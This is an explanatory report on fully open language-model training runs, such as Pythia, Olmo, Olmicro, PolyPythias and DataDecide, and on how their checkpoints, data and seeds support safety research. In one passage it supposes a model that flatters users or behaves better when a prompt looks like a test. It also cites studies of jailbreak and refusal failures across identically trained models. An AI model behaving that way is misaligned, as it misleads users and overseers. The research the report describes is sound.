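# Fully Open Training Runs as Research Tools for AI Safety, and Whether Philanthropy Should Fund Them

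## What a fully open training run is, and who pays for one

In a fully open training run, the developer publishes nearly everything involved in making a language model: the finished model, the text it learned from, the training code, and copies of the model saved along the way. Most developers publish much less. The strongest commercial models stay on their makers' servers, where outsiders can send them questions and read the answers. Several companies, many of them Chinese, let anyone download the finished model but keep the training text private. A small group of nonprofits, universities and firms releases the rest too, and researchers use these releases to study how a model came to behave as it does. Some of these researchers work on AI safety, which aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Whether money set aside for safety should pay for more such runs is an open question.

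### How developers train a language model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. Its parameters, or weights, determine how it computes these probabilities. They are millions or billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. A "7B" model has seven billion parameters.

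Training adjusts the weights. The computer takes a batch of text, checks what probability the model gave to each token that really came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made those probabilities higher. For a text of T tokens x₁ to x_T and weights θ, the quantity that training pushes down is the average loss:

L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σ log p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

The loss would reach zero only if the model gave each correct next token a probability of one. After each update, the computer moves to a new batch. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues trained the first 7B OLMo model on 2.46 trillion tokens in batches of about four million, or roughly 600,000 updates (*Accelerating the Science of Language Models*, 2024).

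This long first stage of training on general text is called pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors. Those figures describe the industry's large runs, and fully open runs are far smaller. Ai2 pretrained its Olmo 3 model family on at most 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs), according to its November 2025 announcement.

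Olmo 3's pretraining used 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and mathematics. Mid-training, a shorter stage on curated and harder material, used 100 billion tokens, and a further stage on very long documents used about 50 billion. Post-training then turned the resulting "base model", which only continues text, into a model that answers questions. Post-training usually has several steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples of good answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and earns a reward for those that pass some check, such as a correct result in arithmetic. Developers also teach models to refuse harmful requests mostly during post-training.

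The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. A release that documents only pretraining would therefore miss some of what shapes current models' behaviour.

Two more terms matter for everything that follows. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training. A random seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the data. With the same data and code but another seed, a developer gets a different set of final weights, and possibly a model that behaves differently. One can write the whole business as

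final weights = F(data, recipe, seed)

where the recipe covers the architecture and all the training settings. An open-weight release hands over the left side of this equation. A fully open release adds the data and the recipe, along with some of the values the weights passed through on the way. In the best cases the record is exact: from what Groeneveld and colleagues released, anyone can reconstruct the contents of every batch and the order in which the model saw them.

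### From API access to a full release

At the closed end of the market, a developer offers its model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send text to the model and get text back. Irene Solaiman's scale of openness, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), has six levels: fully closed, staged access, hosted access, API access, downloadable and fully open. The differences that matter for research on training fit into three rows.

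| Level | What outsiders receive | What they can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Answers to their prompts | Test behaviour from outside | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) |
| Open-weight | The final weights | Also examine the model's internals, retrain it further and run it privately | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints | Also search the training text, compare stages and repeat the training with a change | Apertus 1.5 (ETH Zürich, EPFL and CSCS) |

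Sources disagree about where to divide these classes. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) places another class between the last two rows: systems that meet the definition of the Open Source Initiative, a body that certifies software licences. That definition requires detailed information about the training data but not the data themselves, and a description is of little use to someone who needs to search the corpus. The paper's own category of fully open AI requires data and code, but its list of components does not name checkpoints, which safety researchers need for much of their work. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) go further than most and count five axes of openness (weights, data, code, recipes and values). By values they mean a published charter for how the model should behave. They also concede that fully open models are becoming rarer as costs rise,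 and still trail their open-weight peers in capability.

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria on pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 criteria on average, while the 14 releases classed as open source or reproducible met 16.07. The lowest-scoring release in the second group met 14, and the highest-scoring open-weight release met 10. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because access to data and code both defines the groups and earns points. Still, no release in either group met all 24 criteria, and none earned credit for documenting the overlap between its training data and the tests used to evaluate it. A researcher who has the data can often work out the missing answer, but calling a release "open" tends to obscure the work this takes.

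The number of released checkpoints also varies widely among fully open runs. Groeneveld and colleagues released hundreds. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the chip maker AMD with six published checkpoints, one from the end of each major stage. Only the larger set lets outsiders follow how a model changes over the course of pretraining.

### Why safety researchers want the process as well as the product

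Suppose a model flatters its users, or behaves better when the prompt looks like a test. Someone with only the final weights can measure this behavior, look for signs of it inside the network and try to train it away. Explaining where it came from is harder, because the cause lies in the data and the training steps. Researchers use the data and training steps in three main ways.

One is tracing a behaviour back to training text. Ai2's OlmoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that are related to an answer from Olmo. Outside groups have done this kind of work on a larger scale. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes how researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions can make progress look greater than it is. This matters for safety because tests for dangerous abilities can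 be distorted in the same way. However, Ai2 is promoting its own models, and its other examples (demographic bias in clinical uses, knowledge cutoffs and reasoning about drug names) are not closely related to deception or loss of control. Tracing is also limited because a matching passage shows that the model could have learned the behaviour from that text, but not whether it would have learned it anyway.

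Checkpoints let researchers find out when in training a behaviour appeared. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how a model's last layer comes to turn internal states into token probabilities, followed several Pythia models through 32 checkpoints each. Twenty of these came from the first 10,000 of 143,000 updates, so the study depended on the developers having saved many early copies. Checkpoints from post-training are more widely spaced and show only which stage introduced a habit. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses Olmo models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, saved before post-training, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and at the end. If a model starts to flatter users between two of these points, researchers can begin looking for the cause in one dataset. The six Instella-MoE checkpoints could be used in the same way, but they cannot show when an ability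 appeared during the 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining.

The most powerful use of a fully open training run is to repeat it with one thing changed. A researcher removes a class of documents, trains a new model in the same way, and compares the two. If the behaviour disappears, the documents were a cause of it, which searching the data could not have established. Developers already run such experiments for engineering purposes. To test a change in the network's design, Liu and colleagues trained versions of their model on 200 billion tokens each. Adding a gate to one component raised the average benchmark score from 49.86 to 50.33. But they trained each version only once, so it is unclear how much of the 0.47-point difference would remain with another random seed. Safety experiments have the same problem, and a rare behaviour may vary more between seeds than an average over fifteen benchmarks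 does.

Downloading the data and code from a fully open run costs almost nothing, but repeating the training means paying for the computing again. *Learning to Read Out* observed models of up to seven billion parameters but used models of 31 million parameters for its own controlled training runs. This compromise is common, but results from the small models may not hold in the large ones.

Safety teams inside the big companies can do all three kinds of work on stronger models than outsiders can study. But the companies keep their data and checkpoints private, so others cannot check or extend the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes limited public knowledge of how developers build and safeguard the most advanced models, but acknowledges that secrecy sometimes protects legitimate trade interests. Fully open runs instead give outsiders a weaker model whose training history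 they can see.

### Who trains fully open models, and with what money

A handful of organisations train most fully open models. EleutherAI, a research nonprofit that grew out of an online group of volunteers, made the Pythia suite. Olmo comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit created by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen (Axios, *Allen Institute for AI releases fully open-source large language model*). The Swiss AI Initiative, which includes the public universities ETH Zürich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre CSCS, made the Apertus models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. LLM360, an open-model project, released Amber and the K2 series. It works with the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), part of a university in Abu Dhabi, and IFM made K2 Horizon, which has 375 billion parameters. AMD trains its Instella models on processors it sells.

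Philanthropy, public grants, donated computing and company budgets support these groups, and a single run often draws on several of them. Ai2 began with a philanthropist's gift, but for the first OLMo models Groeneveld and colleagues used computing from LUMI, a publicly funded European supercomputer, and from MosaicML, a company owned by Databricks. The two clusters use chips from rival makers, which also let the team compare hardware by training the same 7B model on both. After two trillion tokens, the results were nearly identical.

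Each type of funder has its own purposes. Xu and colleagues present Apertus as public infrastructure and an alternative to dependence on a few providers. They trained the first version on text in more than 1,000 languages and honoured website owners' requests to stay out of the data, even for pages collected before the request. Those priorities are sensible for a Swiss public project but have little to do with whether models deceive their overseers. Much of AMD's report is about training and serving speed on AMD hardware. Donated computing covers processors but not salaries. Safety research benefits from all of this largely as a side effect. That is an argument for dedicated funding, but funders may end up paying for work that would have happened anyway.

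It is harder to learn what a run costs than what went into it. In the audit by Islam and Zaman, only two of the 41 releases fully met the criterion on computing used for the final training. Olmo 3 scored lower than its predecessor on that criterion and on naming who provided the computing. For the top of the range, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

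A funder concerned with AI safety therefore has to decide which training runs to support from a wide range of scales. A university group can train a model of a few million parameters dozens of times with different data and seeds. Models with hundreds of billions of parameters are more likely to show the behaviours that worry people, but hardly anyone could afford to train one twice. Strong open-weight models are already free to download, so a new run is worth funding only if it allows experiments that those models do not. A sufficiently capable new model might also give more people access to dangerous abilities.

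## Pythia and Olmicro: small model families built for studying how models learn

Pythia is a family of sixteen language models that EleutherAI released in 2023 so that researchers could study how a model changes during training and how those changes depend on its size. No public set of models had allowed both comparisons. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) reports that, among the families then available, OPT came with as few as two checkpoints per model, BLOOM with eight and GPT-Neo with 30. An earlier study of memorisation had made do with GPT-Neo, although the GPT-Neo models had trained on slightly different data in different orders. Most other work on training used models that outsiders could not obtain.

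Stability AI, a company better known for image generators, supplied the computing power for training, and CoreWeave, a cloud provider, supplied some for evaluation. Dutch and British public research money supported two authors. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge no grant from a funder of AI safety work.

### What Pythia holds constant

Pythia has eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a version of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. Every run lasted 143,000 updates of about 2.1 million tokens each, or 300 billion tokens in total. For each version of the Pile, all eight models trained on the same text in the same order, so the 70M and 12B models trained on the same passages at update 40,000. A published tool can reconstruct every batch.

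The team saved one checkpoint before training began, ten more at updates 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 updates. That makes 1 + 10 + 143 = 154 checkpoints for each model.

To keep the models comparable across sizes, the team gave up choices that might have improved individual models. All eight use the same batch size and the same arrangement of layers. The batch size is four to eight times larger than usual for models under a billion parameters, and other developers advise against the layer arrangement below six billion. The models still performed about as well as OPT models of the same size. To the team's surprise, removing duplicates from the training data brought no clear benefit. The deduplicated Pile holds only 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it went through it about one and a half times, but the second pass did not visibly lower their benchmark scores.

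### Three experiments that final weights could not support

The paper includes three case studies, which Biderman and colleagues chose because no earlier model suite would have allowed them.

One experiment tested whether the balance of pronouns in the training text affects how strongly a model links occupations with gender. The team took models of 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B parameters, all trained on deduplicated text, and reran the last 7% of training (21 billion tokens) from a saved checkpoint. They used the same text in the same order but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the 1.4B model, they also reran the last 21%. On WinoBias, which tests which pronoun a model connects with an occupation, stereotyped answers became less common at every size, and the 6.9B model ended up leaning against the stereotype. CrowS-Pairs, another bias test, also showed a reduction, but its results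 fluctuated during training, and the team could not tell whether the model or the test was unstable.

Isolating the effect of the pronouns requires the checkpoint, the exact training text that remained, and the optimizer state, a running record of recent updates that the training program uses to calculate the next one. Someone with only the finished 6.9B model could train it further on text full of feminine pronouns, but the resulting model would have had more training than the original, on different text, so any difference between the two could not be attributed to the pronouns alone.

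The memorisation study began from a guess that turned out to be wrong. Several of the authors had expected models to memorise late text more often, because the network has had less time to absorb it into what it already knows. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. If position makes no difference, memorised passages should occur at random with a constant average rate λ, and the number k in any batch should follow the Poisson distribution:

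P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

The counts for the 12B model fitted this distribution closely, both with and without deduplication. A developer therefore cannot protect private text by placing it early in the run. Biderman and colleagues recommend placing it early anyway, so that the developer can notice memorisation before the run ends. A researcher with only the final weights and an unordered copy of the Pile could have counted the memorised passages but not worked out when the model saw them. The evidence for the fit is a graphical comparison, which would show a strong trend over time but might miss a slight one.

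For the study of term frequency, the team tested many checkpoints on simple arithmetic and trivia questions. They also counted how often the relevant numbers and names had appeared in the text each checkpoint had seen so far. In models of 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy began to track frequency after about 65,000 updates, 45% of the way through training. Earlier checkpoints and smaller models showed little of this pattern. The team needed both the checkpoints and the data order, because each count had to cover only the text that checkpoint had seen. The result is only a correlation, and the smallest models provide little evidence for or against it because they rarely answered correctly.

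### From Pythia to Olmicro

Researchers still use Pythia. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (October 2026) uses 27 Pythia checkpoints, eleven of them from the first 512 updates. It has no Olmo 2 or Olmo 3 checkpoints between the start of training and update 1,000.

But the Pythia models are weak by current standards. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the announcement of a successor suite on 30 November 2026, reports that Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The model can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, a few pages of text. *Olmicro* (2026), a Korean summary of Ai2's technical report, reports that it solves fewer than 5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Researchers can't use a model this weak to find out when mathematical ability appears.

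Newer small models do much better, but most are released only as final weights. The small versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 also learned partly from the outputs of a larger teacher model, so comparing them across sizes mixes the effect of size with the effect of the teacher. Olmo 3, Marin and Apertus are fully open and stronger, but they start at seven or eight billion parameters, which makes repeated pretraining expensive.

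Olmicro consists of five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Pythia uses only attention layers, which compare the current token with every earlier one, so their memory use grows with the length of the text. Olmicro's models are hybrids that repeat a block of four recurrent layers and one attention layer. A recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size summary of the text and updates it with each token. By Ai2's estimate, reported in oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), the 2.7B model needs 1.55 gibibytes of working memory for a text of 64,000 tokens, compared with 7.50 if every layer used attention. Ai2 had already tested a larger hybrid in *Olmo Hybrid*, where it beat Olmo 3 on standard evaluations of pretraining and mid-training. Qwen3.5, a recent open-weight family, also mixes the two kinds of layer, so Olmicro is closer than Pythia to what developers now build.

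| | Pythia (2023) | Olmicro (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes | Eight, from 70M to 12B | Five, from 275M to 2.7B |
| Pretraining tokens | About 300 billion at every size | 423 billion to 5.07 trillion, rising with size |
| Stages | Pretraining | Pretraining, mid-training, long-context extension |
| Layers | Attention only | Four recurrent to one attention |
| Longest input | 2,048 tokens | About 64,000 tokens |
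| Checkpoints | 154 per model, closely spaced at the start | 1,707 in total, mostly one per 1,000 updates |

The token budgets matter most for the design of experiments. Pythia's smallest model trained on almost 16,000 tokens per parameter and its largest on 26, not counting the parameters that store the vocabulary. Ai2 fixed the ratio at 2,000 for all five Olmicro models, so none of them is as lightly trained for its size as Pythia-12B. But the largest Olmicro model trained on twelve times as much text as the smallest, so a difference between them could come from the amount of text or from the size of the model. Comparing checkpoints at equal token counts only partly solves this, because Ai2 lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to zero by the end of pretraining, and an earlier checkpoint from a large model has not been through that last phase. The fixed ratio also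 limits how large the models can be, since one with about three billion parameters would use up Ai2's entire pool of roughly six trillion pretraining tokens.

After pretraining, Ai2 trained every model on another 100 billion curated tokens, and then on 100 billion more to extend the length of text it can handle. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights with a fresh optimizer, so a researcher can take any pretraining checkpoint and try a different mid-training mixture on it. Ai2 also released the training logs and a set of shorter architecture experiments. Its announcement doesn't mention closely spaced early checkpoints like Pythia's, so Pythia remains the better record of the first thousand updates. Ai2 pretrained the 275M model in about a day on one eight-GPU machine, so a university group could rerun the start of that model's pretraining and save its own early checkpoints.

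On Ai2's own collection of benchmarks, Olmicro 2.7B averages 56.5 points. SmolLM3 3B, a similar model that used more than twice as many tokens, averages 56.7. In mathematics and code, Olmicro trails Qwen2.5 3B and Falcon-H1 3B. Ai2 also fitted a trend of the following form to the four smaller models and extended it to the largest:

score ≈ a + b · log(number of parameters)

The prediction for the 2.7B model was within 0.3 points of its actual score. That error is small, since scores rise from 27.4 to 56.5 across the suite, or nearly nine points per doubling of size. But this was a single prediction, one doubling ahead, and it was for an average over five groups of tasks. Averages often rise smoothly while individual skills appear abruptly, and safety researchers usually care about individual skills.

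Ai2 also reports good results from post-training. Reinforcement learning raised the 2.7B model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, from 37.4% to 77.3%, according to oaoage. But the release contains only base models and omits the post-training code, so anyone who wants to trace refusal in Olmicro has to post-train it first.

### A training study, step by step

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked whether different models acquire skills in the same order. Their main comparison covers ten models with public checkpoints: four Pythia models from 410M to 12B, Olmo 2 at 1B, 7B and 13B, Olmo 3 at 7B, and two 7B models from LLM360. They excluded Pythia's smallest models because they performed too poorly. The team took about 20 checkpoints from each model within the first trillion tokens of training.

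They then wrote 91 tasks with short answers that a program can check. Fifty-three are simple, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. The other 38 chain simple operations together. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires forming the word and capitalising it. Because the researchers built the chains, they knew which simple tasks each chain depends on.

They ran the tasks at every checkpoint and recorded when each model first passed a fixed level of accuracy. For a task τ and a model m, with the threshold at 80%, the date of emergence is

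t*(τ, m) = the earliest checkpoint t at which accuracy(τ, m, t) > 0.8

This gives every model a ranking of tasks from earliest to latest, with all the tasks it never learned sharing last place. To compare two models, the team calculated Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of tasks and dᵢ is the gap between the two models' ranks for task i. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and a value near 0 means unrelated ones.

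Across the 45 pairs of models, ρ ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with an average of 0.81. Copying text emerged first and multi-step arithmetic emerged late. In 54 of 76 comparisons, a chained task emerged no earlier than either of the simple tasks it depends on. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in three it emerged before both.

The agreement depends a lot on how emergence is defined. When the team dated each skill from the point where a model reached 80% of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.50, and the lowest correlation for any pair was 0.08. Liu and colleagues argue that this alternative is misleading because a weak model can reach 80% of a poor best score early without being able to do the task. That is a fair point, but the fixed threshold is also biased. Every model reaches 80% late or never on hard tasks, so some of the agreement may only reflect which tasks are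 hard.

Finally, the team extracted a function vector for each task, a list of numbers that summarises the model's internal state while it performs the task. They predicted how accuracy on a chained task would develop, using only the learning curves of tasks with similar vectors. The predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variation, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could use such forecasts to notice when a model gains abilities earlier than expected. None of the 91 tasks involves deception or dangerous knowledge, so it is unknown whether this would work for the abilities that worry safety researchers.

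Using a model's answers to date when it learned a skill can also be misleading, as *Learning to Read Out* shows in Pythia-6.9B. The paper used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states, to tell whether a sentence needs a singular or a plural verb. By update 512 the probe was almost always right, while the model's own answers were still at chance. The lag is largest at the start of training, so it should make little difference to a study with 20 widely spaced checkpoints. But it could mislead a team that tested very early checkpoints for a dangerous ability and looked only at the answers.

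Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, supported one of the skill-order study's authors through a technical AI safety grant, and a US National Science Foundation programme provided computing. The grant paid for analysis of models that other people had already trained.

### Whether findings on small models carry over to large ones

All of this evidence comes from models of at most 13 billion parameters, and some of the research supports the sceptical view that little of it applies to larger models.

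Researchers at Anthropic, Stanford and other institutions trained Olmo models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with two artificial tasks mixed in, according to The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills*. They varied the frequency of the tasks from about a thousand examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models reliably learned the tasks when they were rare. In a small model, each rare example shifts the weights a little, and the updates that follow on ordinary text undo most of the shift before the next example arrives. A large model learns the ordinary text sooner. That text then changes the weights less, so what the model learned from the rare examples lasts. A harmful behaviour that depends on a few documents in a huge corpus would be similarly rare, so its absence from a small model is weak evidence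 that a large one trained on the same text would lack it.

The term-frequency effect found in Pythia may also be absent from Olmicro. It appeared only in Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, and the largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion. The threshold may be different for Olmicro 2.7B, which was trained on about seventeen times as much text as any Pythia model.

Other findings hold over a wide range of sizes. The pronoun experiment reduced bias in models from 70M to 6.9B parameters, and more strongly in the larger ones. Models of different sizes also acquire simple skills in a fairly similar order, though the similarity falls as the gap in size grows. Liu and colleagues found that Pythia-12B's ranking of tasks correlates at 0.91 with that of the 2.8B model, 0.82 with the 1.4B model and 0.79 with the 410M model. For Olmo 2, the 13B model correlates at 0.93 with the 7B model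 but only 0.72 with the 1B model. These figures don't show how far the decline would continue at 100 billion parameters or more.

Findings from one model family may not hold in another, even when the models are similar in size. *Learning to Read Out* found that the last layer of Pythia reorganises between roughly 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training in the 160M, 1B and 6.9B models. In Olmo 2 7B, which is about the size of the largest of these, a similar early change was not clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.12). The two families differ in architecture, vocabulary and training recipe, any of which could be responsible. The same caution applies to Olmicro, which has recurrent layers that Pythia lacks.

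Small suites are most useful to safety researchers when an effect appears at several model sizes and grows with size, as the pronoun effect did. Researchers then have a good reason to pay for a test on a larger model. When a small model fails to learn something because the relevant text is rare, researchers can add more of that text until the model learns it, though the experiment then shows what happens when such text is common.

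## PolyPythias and DataDecide: repeating a run with other seeds and other data

The original Pythia suite contains one run for each combination of model size and corpus, so it can't show how much a result would vary if researchers trained the same model again. If the 1.4B model shows a behavior that the 410M model lacks, the cause may be the extra parameters or chance, since a second 1.4B run might have lacked the behavior too. Two suites from 2025 include repeated runs. PolyPythias reruns Pythia's training with other random seeds, and DataDecide applies one training setup to 25 corpora with three seeds each.

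### Why the same recipe produces different models

The seed sets a run's starting weights and data order, and the hardware adds further randomness. In Pythia's training code, a new seed also changes which documents are next to each other, because the program shuffles documents before packing them into training sequences.

Two runs with the same seeds can still differ, because seeds don't control the hardware. Computers round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the sum. To three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if one adds from left to right, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, but 101 if one adds the two small numbers first. Training adds up enormous quantities of numbers on many processors at once, and the order can differ from run to run. The differences are tiny at first, but they can grow because each update starts from the weights left by the previous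 one.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by retraining a 1B model twice with the same seed, code, data and starting weights as the original. The copies' refusal patterns were barely more similar to the original's, or to each other's, than those of models trained with different seeds are. The earlier equation for the final weights therefore needs the hardware as another input.

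Changing the starting weights, the data order or both seems to produce about the same variation in final loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained 300M-parameter models on a small amount of text, five times under each condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the weights and the order changed, 0.0076 when only the weights changed and 0.0072 when only the order changed. If the two effects added independently, changing both would give √(0.0076² + 0.0072²) ≈ 0.0105. The measured value was lower, which suggests that any small disturbance is enough to produce most of the variation, although five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

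Loss also varies less across seeds than many other measures. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight seeds of a 1.3B model trained on 100 billion tokens, and the differences remained substantial even when the data order stayed fixed.

The error bars that usually accompany benchmark scores describe only how much a score would change with different test questions, so they don't cover any of this. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, put that error at ±3.4 percentage points for a test of 1,000 questions and found that the variation between training runs was about twice as large. Its authors concede that they had been reporting differences too small for their method to detect.

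### PolyPythias: ten seeds at five sizes

Researchers took up the problem before the current generation of models. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Thibault Sellam and colleagues released 25 versions of BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words, each trained with a different seed. All 25 are the same size, and only five come with intermediate checkpoints. The same year, another group released ten GPT-2 runs in two sizes.

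*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest set of runs repeated with different seeds for models that predict the next token. It adds nine new seeds at each of five Pythia sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters). With the existing runs, that makes ten seeds per size and fifty runs, with 154 checkpoints each. Stability AI again provided the computing.

In these fifty runs, the starting weights and the data order change together. To separate their effects, the team trained six more 160M models. According to EleutherAI's release list, *PolyPythias*, three differ from the original 160M model only in data order and three only in starting weights. The paper links to these models but doesn't analyse them separately, so anyone could still make that comparison by running the evaluations.

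Most averages were stable across seeds. At each model size, runs with different seeds reached similar accuracy on the benchmarks and followed a similar timetable. Scores began to rise above guessing around update 1,000, and probes of the models' internal states found most grammatical information in place by about update 10,000. Probe results also followed nearly the same course across model sizes, with average correlations between 0.94 and 0.99. Any two curves that rise and level off at about the same time will correlate strongly, so these correlations are less impressive than they look. They still support using one seed to date when a broad skill appears.

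Individual answers were much less stable. To compare two seeds question by question, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa settled at about 0.5. On a four-option test where models use each option equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that models trained from two different seeds choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Two models with the same score can therefore disagree on more than a third of the questions. Some of this disagreement must come from very small models guessing, and stronger models may agree more. But a safety researcher can't rely on a stable average to know how a model handles one particular kind of request.

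Measures of gender bias also varied widely. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to small, unreliable bias tests rather than real differences between the models. They may be right, but a researcher with one run and one such test still cannot tell an unreliable measurement from a real difference.

Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model, had sudden jumps in training loss and ended with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. If EleutherAI had used one of these seeds for the original suite, researchers would have treated a failed run as normal for a 410M model. The same problem arises with any behaviour that appears in only some runs. If it appears in a fraction p of runs, the chance that it appears in none of n runs with different seeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of two in ten, that chance is 51% for three seeds and 11% for ten.

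The team also looked for early signs of trouble by calculating statistics of the weights at each checkpoint and fitting a model that sorts checkpoints into five states. The two bad runs left the usual sequence of states long before their scores fell. But the method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 updates to predict final performance reliably, and stopping a run that late would save little money.

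The 14M agreement figures in PolyPythias probably mix the effect of the seed with the effect of the data. The paper measured agreement by comparing every other seed with the default, which at 14M was the model hosted on EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M* page. According to a note on that page, until 27 February 2026 it hosted a model trained on the deduplicated Pile instead of the standard Pile. Outsiders can check this only because EleutherAI released both the models and the training text.

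### DataDecide: the same training on 25 corpora

PolyPythias holds the text constant, while *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) varies it. *DataDecide* uses 25 data recipes assembled from public corpora, and some recipes differ by a single decision. For example, four are versions of the Dolma corpus without code, without code or mathematics, without Reddit, and without a collection of instruction data. Others apply stricter quality filters or mix two corpora in different proportions.

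The team trained each of the 25 recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds, or 25 × 14 × 3 = 1,050 models. A full run used 100 tokens per parameter, which is 100 billion tokens for a 1B model. All three seeds ran to completion at 1B, but at smaller sizes the team stopped the second and third seeds early to save compute.

Their main question was whether small models can tell a developer which corpus to use for a large one. For each pair of recipes, they checked whether the recipe that did better at a small size also did better at 1B, where they averaged over the three seeds. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which this holds:

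decision accuracy = (pairs with the correct winner) / (all pairs)

The 25 recipes form 300 pairs. Ranking the recipes with 150M models correctly predicted the better recipe at 1B in about 80% of pairs, or about 240, compared with 150 expected by chance. A 150M run takes about one-fiftieth of the compute of a 1B run. None of eight versions of fitting a curve through several small sizes and extending it to 1B predicted better.

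Some of the 60 wrong predictions are probably near-ties that other seeds at 1B could have reversed. Others may be crossovers, where one recipe leads in small models but another overtakes it in larger ones. A ranking at a single size cannot predict crossovers. Magnusson and colleagues found the two explanations hard to separate.

The 80% is also an average over ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Results on school science questions were predictable with very small models, while results on SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, were hard to predict at every size. The team improved its forecasts on some tasks by recording the probability a small model gives to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. Forecasts for two programming benchmarks went from nearly useless to about 80% accurate, because the probability rises before the model can solve any of the problems. Forecasts for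 two mathematics benchmarks didn't improve. Safety researchers could use the same method to look for early traces of an ability that small models don't yet show, though DataDecide doesn't test for dangerous abilities.

Chang and colleagues have since used the suite to study safety. They built 150 models on it and found that a model's data recipe had more effect than its particular pretraining run on how often it failed to refuse harmful requests, but the run had more effect on which requests it failed to refuse. A team testing a data filter can therefore expect a clearer answer about the overall failure rate than about which failures remain.

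DataDecide used about 820,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. The US National Science Foundation supported the work, and one author had funding from AI2050, a programme of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. The acknowledgements list no funder devoted to AI safety.

### How many seeds a safety experiment needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether leaving out some class of documents changes a model's score on a safety test. They train n models with the documents and n without. If the score has a standard deviation of σ between seeds, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). By the usual convention, an experiment should run a 5% risk of a false alarm and have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. This requires the true difference δ to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, which gives

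n ≈ 2 · 2.8² · (σ/δ)² ≈ 16 · (σ/δ)²

The team also has to estimate σ from the same few runs, which adds one or two seeds per arm.

Published values of σ vary widely. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2 percentage points at 1B parameters for some recipes on most tasks. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) gives 0.4 to 0.6 points for two baselines at 1.34B, averaged over a group of tests, and less than 0.1 at 3.33B. Each of these figures comes from three seeds, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate.

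Behaviour may also vary more than ability. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that measures of cognitive bias varied somewhat more between fine-tuning seeds than scores on the MMLU exam did. For some biases, one seed produced almost no effect while another produced a strong one. The table therefore uses both a low and a high value for σ.

| True difference between the arms | Seeds per arm if σ = 0.5 points | Seeds per arm if σ = 2 points |
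|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 2 | 6 |
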